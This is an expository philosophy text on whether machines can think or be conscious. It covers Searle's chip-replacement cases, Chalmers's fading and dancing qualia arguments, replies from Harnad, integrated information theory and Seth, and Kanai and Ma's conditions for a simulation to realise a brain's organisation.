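A different demon raises a problem for anyone who emphasises what the brain is made of. This demon ignores what the woman's neurons are doing and fires each one on a timetable copied from an earlier conversation. Every neuron is real and fires on time with its usual chemistry, but no neuron has any effect on another. If someone asks her a new question, she gives the old answer. A functionalist would say that she no longer understands what people say to her. Searle said that the first woman understood because her neurons had kept their powers. That reason seems to apply here too, but it would be very odd to say that this woman understands the question. If Searle denies that she does, he must accept that thought requires the right organisation, even if it also requires neurons.

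### Searle's silicon brains

Searle invented his own replacement cases in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A patient is going blind because his brain is deteriorating, and his doctors replace more and more of it with silicon chips. Searle considers three possible results:

| What happens to the patient's experience | What happens to his behaviour |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | It stays the same |
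| It shrinks to nothing | It stays the same, so his voice reports a red object that he cannot see |
| It stays the same | It gradually stops, until the doctors think he is dead |

Searle used these cases to argue that a mind does not consist of behaviour. He held that the brain causes mental states, which cause behaviour, but that mental states and behaviour can in principle exist without each other. He did not claim to know which result would actually occur.

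The patient whose experience disappears bears on whether organisation is enough, unlike the paralysed patient, who would not be paralysed if the chips sent the right signals to his muscles. Searle says the patient losing his experience wants to cry out that he is going blind while he hears his own voice describe the red object. But if the chips send the same signals as the neurons they replaced, his remaining neurons are behaving exactly as they did when he could see, so it is hard to explain what in his brain could produce the wish to cry out. Searle could make the story more consistent by saying instead that the patient's thoughts fade along with his sight.

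### What depends on organisation alone

Chalmers turned such cases into a general theory in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, an essay he wrote in the 1990s. He calls causal organisation "causal topology" and describes it as "the pattern of interaction among parts", whatever the parts are made of. He calls a property an organisational invariant if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property.

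Copying a system's causal organisation does not preserve most of its properties. Chalmers agrees that if someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would at some point stop digesting, because digestion requires a particular chemistry. Flying requires height, and a hurricane requires moving air, so a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, however well the computer copies the way its parts affect one another. By contrast, three switches wired so that a lamp lights when at least two are on can find a majority just as a committee counting votes does, whatever the switches are made of.

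Chalmers's case for machine minds then runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently detailed computation can specify the causal organisation of a brain, with a separate part for each neuron or for something smaller.
2. Anything that implements this computation has that organisation. (His conditions on implementation, which exclude Searle's wall, are meant to guarantee this.)
3. Having a mind is an organisational invariant.
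4. Therefore anything that implements the computation has a mind like the one that goes with that brain.

Searle and Chalmers agree that simulated rain isn't wet, but they disagree about whether minds are like rain or like counting votes, which a computer can actually do.

Chalmers treats thought and consciousness differently. He thinks causal roles characterise what he calls psychological properties, such as belief, learning and perception. If a chip brain has the same causal organisation as the brain of a person who believes it is raining, it has a state with the same role as that belief, and on his view this is enough for it to have the belief too. This is almost true by definition if functionalism is true, so it will not persuade Searle, who thinks having content is more than playing a role.

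Part of the role also lies outside the head. Suppose a computer with no camera copies the woman's brain just after she has looked out of the window. One of its states may be connected to its other states as her belief was to hers, but later rain will not affect it. On the causal theories of content, copying the organisation of a brain could copy a person's reasoning without fully copying what it is about. The copy might also need the right connections to windows and weather.

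Consciousness is a harder case for Chalmers, because describing a state's causal role does not seem to explain how red looks or how pain feels. Some researchers assume that consciousness is functional. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, for instance, proposes experiments based on the idea that consciousness is a "substrate-free" property of certain computational systems. Chalmers instead gave two arguments for the functional view, both about qualia, the ways experiences feel.

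### Fading qualia

Suppose that a chip brain with the same organisation as a woman's brain would have no experiences at all. Chalmers asks what would happen on the way from one to the other:

1. Surgeons replace her neurons with chips, one at a time, while she looks at a ripe tomato. Each chip affects its neighbours as the neuron did.
2. At the start she sees bright red. At the end, by supposition, she experiences nothing.
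3. Her experience must therefore either disappear suddenly or fade.
4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even a part of one, switches off everything she was experiencing. Nothing else known about the brain suggests that so small a change would do that.
5. If it fades, there is a stage at which the tomato looks faintly pink to her. But her brain's organisation has not changed, so she still says, and believes, that it looks bright red.
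6. She would then be paying attention and reasoning normally and yet be wrong about almost everything she experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that her experience would not fade.

The argument depends on the assumptions that a chip can do everything a neuron does to its neighbours and that a conscious person who is thinking clearly cannot be so badly mistaken about her own experience. Some people who are blind because of brain damage insist that they can see, so beliefs about experience can go badly wrong. But these people also bump into furniture and invent descriptions of what is in front of them, whereas nothing in how the woman functions would reveal her mistake.

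Searle has a better answer: he can deny that she still believes the tomato looks bright red. If her thoughts fade along with her experience, then at the pink stage she only half believes it, and by the end her words mean nothing to her. She would be gradually ceasing to exist, rather than clear-headed but wrong about her own mind. To rule this out, Chalmers has to assume that her beliefs stay the same because their causal roles do. His argument about consciousness therefore depends on functionalism about thought, and someone who rejects that can resist it.

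### Dancing qualia

In his other argument, Chalmers argues against the possibility that the chip brain has experiences of a different kind. For example, ripe tomatoes might look blue to it.

1. Somewhere in the series of replacements there are two stages at which the tomato looks clearly different, although only a small part of the brain differs between them.
2. Surgeons install the chip version of that part next to the version made of neurons, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain.
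3. Someone flips the switch back and forth while the woman looks at the tomato. By supposition, it looks red, then blue, then red again.
4. The two versions have the same organisation, so the rest of her brain carries on as before. She doesn't say that anything has changed, or believe it.
5. It is hardly credible that the tomato could change colour before her eyes like this without her noticing. So the two versions must produce the same experience.

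The crucial assumption is that she could notice the change only if something in her brain's functioning changed. Chalmers says that any other sort of noticing would be "utterly impotent", since she could not even mention it. People do overlook large changes in a picture when something distracts them, but this woman is staring at the tomato and waiting for a change.

Chalmers thinks that a copy without experience is conceivable, and that neither argument proves it logically impossible. In his view, a law of nature ties experience to organisation. This makes him a kind of dualist about consciousness who also thinks machines could be conscious. Searle suspected his opponents of dualism, and he is right about Chalmers, but Chalmers is open about it and his reasons have little to do with computers.

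### Harnad on planets and feelings

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, replied to Chalmers that a computer can mirror a causal structure without having it. He accepts that computation can explain almost any causal process, including thinking, but denies that running the right computation is enough for thinking. His main example is a program that stores numbers for the positions of the planets and uses the law of gravitation to calculate where they will be next, although nothing inside the computer is in orbit. The computer's own causal structure is that of hardware carrying out an algorithm, and it corresponds to the planets only because people can interpret its symbols that way. Harnad compares this to the equation *x*² + *y*² = *r*², which captures the structure of a circle but isn't round.

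The equation is only a written description, so it is not a good comparison for a running program. If an engineer changes Jupiter's stored position in the program, Saturn's changes slightly in the next steps, whether or not anyone interprets the numbers. Chalmers's argument depends only on this pattern of influence. He doesn't think the computer exerts Jupiter's gravity. Harnad's example shows that being a solar system requires more than the pattern, but Chalmers already says the same about flying and digestion.

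Harnad's objection to the dancing qualia argument is more effective. He points out that everyone can see that nothing moves in a simulated solar system, whereas only the thinker can tell whether anything is going on in a mind. If feeling, like moving, depends on some physical property and not on organisation alone, flipping the switch could turn feeling off completely. Harnad does not insist that this property is peculiar to neurons. The person would still say "I am feeling", because Chalmers has stipulated that nothing she says or does can change. Harnad concludes that Chalmers's premise already assumes his conclusion.

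This is right if Chalmers meant to prove his conclusion, but he meant to show that the alternative is incredible, and Harnad's version is less incredible than the original. A person who stops feeling anything can't notice it, just as anaesthetised patients don't notice that they are unconscious. It would be much stranger for an attentive observer not to notice a tomato alternating between red and blue. Chalmers has to rely on the fading qualia argument to show that experience wouldn't disappear.

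If feeling makes no difference to what people say, it seems an accident that their reports of feelings are ever true. Harnad accepts that this is a problem but thinks everyone faces it. In his view, once scientists have explained everything a person does, whether computationally or not, there will be nothing left for feeling to cause, and the question of why people feel at all may be unanswerable.

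Harnad counts a process as cognition only if it feels like something to the one who has it. Someone who uses "thinking" for any process of drawing conclusions from beliefs can accept everything he says about feeling and still hold that a computer thinks.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more exact reason to doubt that an ordinary computer has the causal structure of what it simulates. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The theory's defenders work this out from the physical units and their connections, not from what the system computes. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, report that Findlay and colleagues used the theory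 in 2024 to argue that a computer could perfectly simulate a network of simple logical units without having the same experience as the network.

In a brain, one neuron affects another by sending it a signal. In a computer simulation, the state of each neuron is a number in memory. A processor fetches the number for one neuron, uses it to calculate the number for another, stores the result and moves on to the next pair. The physical connections run between the memory and the processor, and they are the same whether the computer is simulating a brain or a rainstorm.

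A brain made of chips, with one chip for each neuron and wires in place of the connections, could have a physical causal structure close to that of a biological brain. On integrated information theory, then, a woman might remain conscious after surgeons replaced all her neurons with chips, while an exact simulation of her on a desktop computer would not be conscious as she is. The fading and dancing qualia arguments are about replacing neurons with chips, so even if they succeed, it would take a further step to show that the desktop simulation is conscious.

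In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny demon. One demon then gradually takes over from the others, recording the state of each missing neuron on a slip of paper, until it is running around updating all the slips alone, much like the man in the Chinese room. Chalmers thinks the slips still affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did, so consciousness should survive. Defenders of integrated information theory will answer that the slips don't affect one another, because the demon makes all the changes. Searle's concession about Haugeland's demon helps Chalmers here, since that demon also carries all the signals. But the woman in Haugeland's example still has her neurons, so the concession shows only that passing every signal through a single demon does not by itself destroy thought.

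Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware elements as the units is already an outsider's choice, and that the real units of a running simulation might be combinations of those elements. They also question the theory's exclusion postulate, according to which a system is conscious only at the one level of detail where its parts are most integrated. If a system could be conscious at more than one level, a simulation might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever was true of its transistors. They say that whether a simulation could be conscious depends on whether the postulate is true, but they do not claim that it is false.

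None of this counts against machine thought unless thought requires consciousness. A defender of integrated information theory can say that a desktop computer reasons and has beliefs, in a functional sense, but experiences nothing.

### Living processes

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2025 that consciousness may depend on being alive. He calls his view biological naturalism, Searle's name for his own position, but it is more specific than Searle's appeal to causal powers. Candidates for what matters include metabolism, the chemistry of cell membranes and neurotransmitters, and the way an organism maintains itself.

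Views of this kind make it harder to assume that a chip could do everything that a neuron does to its neighbours. A neuron sends signals, but it also takes in oxygen and sugar, gives off waste and releases chemicals that can spread to cells it has no direct connection with. A replacement with all these effects might have to be something like an artificial living cell. A defender of the fading qualia argument can answer that the chips need to copy only the effects that matter to the mind. But the argument was supposed to help us find out which effects those are, so the defender can't start by assuming that metabolism doesn't matter.

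Kanai and Ma ask what the biology contributes. If metabolism matters because it gives a system a need to keep itself going, a machine might have that need too. They accept that an ordinary digital simulation will fail if no other material can play the relevant role. They object only to saying that living matter is required without explaining what it does. It is reasonable to ask for that explanation, but it is just as difficult to explain why organisation alone should produce experience.

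The biological view is also more plausible for some mental states than for others. Hunger and anxiety are closely connected with keeping a body alive. But it is hard to see what metabolism adds to working out 17 plus 25, beyond supplying the energy. Seth's argument is about consciousness, so he can allow that a machine without a metabolism is intelligent.

### When a simulation is an instance

Kanai and Ma give the most exact statement so far of what a machine would have to share with a brain. They call their position intrinsic computational functionalism, because it requires the computation to belong to the machine and not to an observer's description of it. They agree with Searle that simulating a brain is not in itself enough for consciousness, but they think a simulation can also be a real instance of what it simulates. To show how, they separate four relations that people tend to run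 together:

| Relation to the brain | What it requires |
|---|---|
| External simulation | An observer interprets the machine's states as representing the brain's |
| Implementation | The machine's states correspond to those of a computation and change as it requires, for every relevant input and disturbance |
| Intrinsic realisation | The machine implements the computation, and the states are real distinctions in the machine that affect what it does, not groupings an observer has chosen |
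| Duplication | The machine also has the same physical make-up as the brain |

They hold that consciousness requires intrinsic realisation and does not require duplication. A machine that realises a brain's organisation has to meet these conditions:

1. It must be a physical system that actually goes through the states.
2. Its states must be its own, in the sense given in the table.
3. Whenever the brain would go from one state to another, given some input or interference, the machine must make the matching change.
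4. The match must cover the internal parts as well as the output, and must hold for cases that never arise. The parts that would respond in those cases must be ones that help produce the machine's present state.
5. The machine must include a counterpart of anything in the body or the surroundings that belongs to the relevant organisation.

If conscious properties depend only on this organisation, a machine that meets the conditions has the same conscious properties as the brain. Kanai and Ma admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. Since no two brains match exactly, they also have a version for imperfect copies. It assumes that a difference in organisation makes at most *L* times as much difference in experience, so if two organisations differ by less than ε, the experiences differ by less than *L*ε. Nobody yet knows how to measure either difference for a brain.

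### What the conditions rule out

Kanai and Ma illustrate their conditions with a machine that has just two memory cells, *x* and *y*, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, *x* takes the value that *y* had. The new value of *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input was 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is *x*. If both cells start at 0 and the machine receives a single 1, that 1 goes round and round:

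| Step | Input | *x* (output) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If an engineer holds *y* at 0 from the beginning, the 1 never gets into the loop and the output stays at 0. Kanai and Ma want a copy of the machine to respond in the same way to interference like this, as well as to ordinary inputs. Several things that could pass for copies don't:

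| Supposed copy | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| A recording of one run, like a film of a brain | It would show the same outputs even if the input changed |
| A file listing all the connections, like a map of a brain's wiring | Nothing in it goes through the states |
| A lookup table with the right output for every series of inputs | It has no part that does the work of *y*, so there is nothing to hold at 0 |
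| An unfolded network, with fresh parts for every step and no loops | It has a separate *y* for each step, so an engineer would have to hold many parts at 0 instead of one |

Searle would agree about the film and the file, which are easy cases. The lookup table is more interesting because, in principle, it could answer every question correctly. Kanai and Ma can deny that it is conscious without appealing to what it is made of. Under an earlier version of their theory, which considered only inputs and outputs, the table was indistinguishable from the original machine.

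It is less clear that the unfolded network should fail. Its parts do affect one another, and each does what *x* or *y* did at the corresponding step. Kanai and Ma rule it out only if having a lasting part that feeds back into itself matters for consciousness, and they leave that open.

To answer a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989), Kanai and Ma require that the responding parts be active. Imagine a machine that plays back one fixed run, with spare machinery that would take over if anything went differently. Connecting the spare machinery means the machine would respond correctly in every case, but it is absurd that connecting something that never moves could switch on an experience. Kanai and Ma say that such idle parts do not count. But many neurons stay silent during any particular thought, and removing one of them might leave that thought unchanged. Presumably these neurons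 should count, so the rule needs to distinguish a silent neuron from idle machinery. Perhaps the difference is that the silent neuron still receives signals, though they are too weak to make it fire.

Kanai and Ma leave it open whether an ordinary computer that simulates a brain meets their conditions. In some ways it looks like a good candidate, because the memory location for a simulated neuron lasts from step to step, and if an engineer changed the number in it, the later states of the other simulated neurons would change too. But the engineer could also stop the processor when it had updated only half of the simulated neurons in a step, and nothing done to a brain corresponds to that. Whether this counts as a difference depends on which kinds of interference are relevant. Kanai and Ma say that the system's own physical organisation should determine this, but they don't yet have a method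 for working it out, or a rule for choosing the level of detail at which to compare two systems.

They conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say what relevant structure it lacks. Searle never did this for neurons and chips, so the challenge is fair. But anyone who says that a simulation is conscious must also identify the structure that matters and show that the simulation has it, and nobody has done that either.

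The same conditions could apply to thought. The woman's belief that it is raining depends on how her brain is organised and, if causal theories of content are right, on her connections with the weather. The fifth condition would then require a copy to have similar connections. An engineer could check the copy's organisation and connections without settling whether it felt anything. But these would make its state a belief about the rain only if having content consists in being organised and connected in the right way, and Searle denies that it does.
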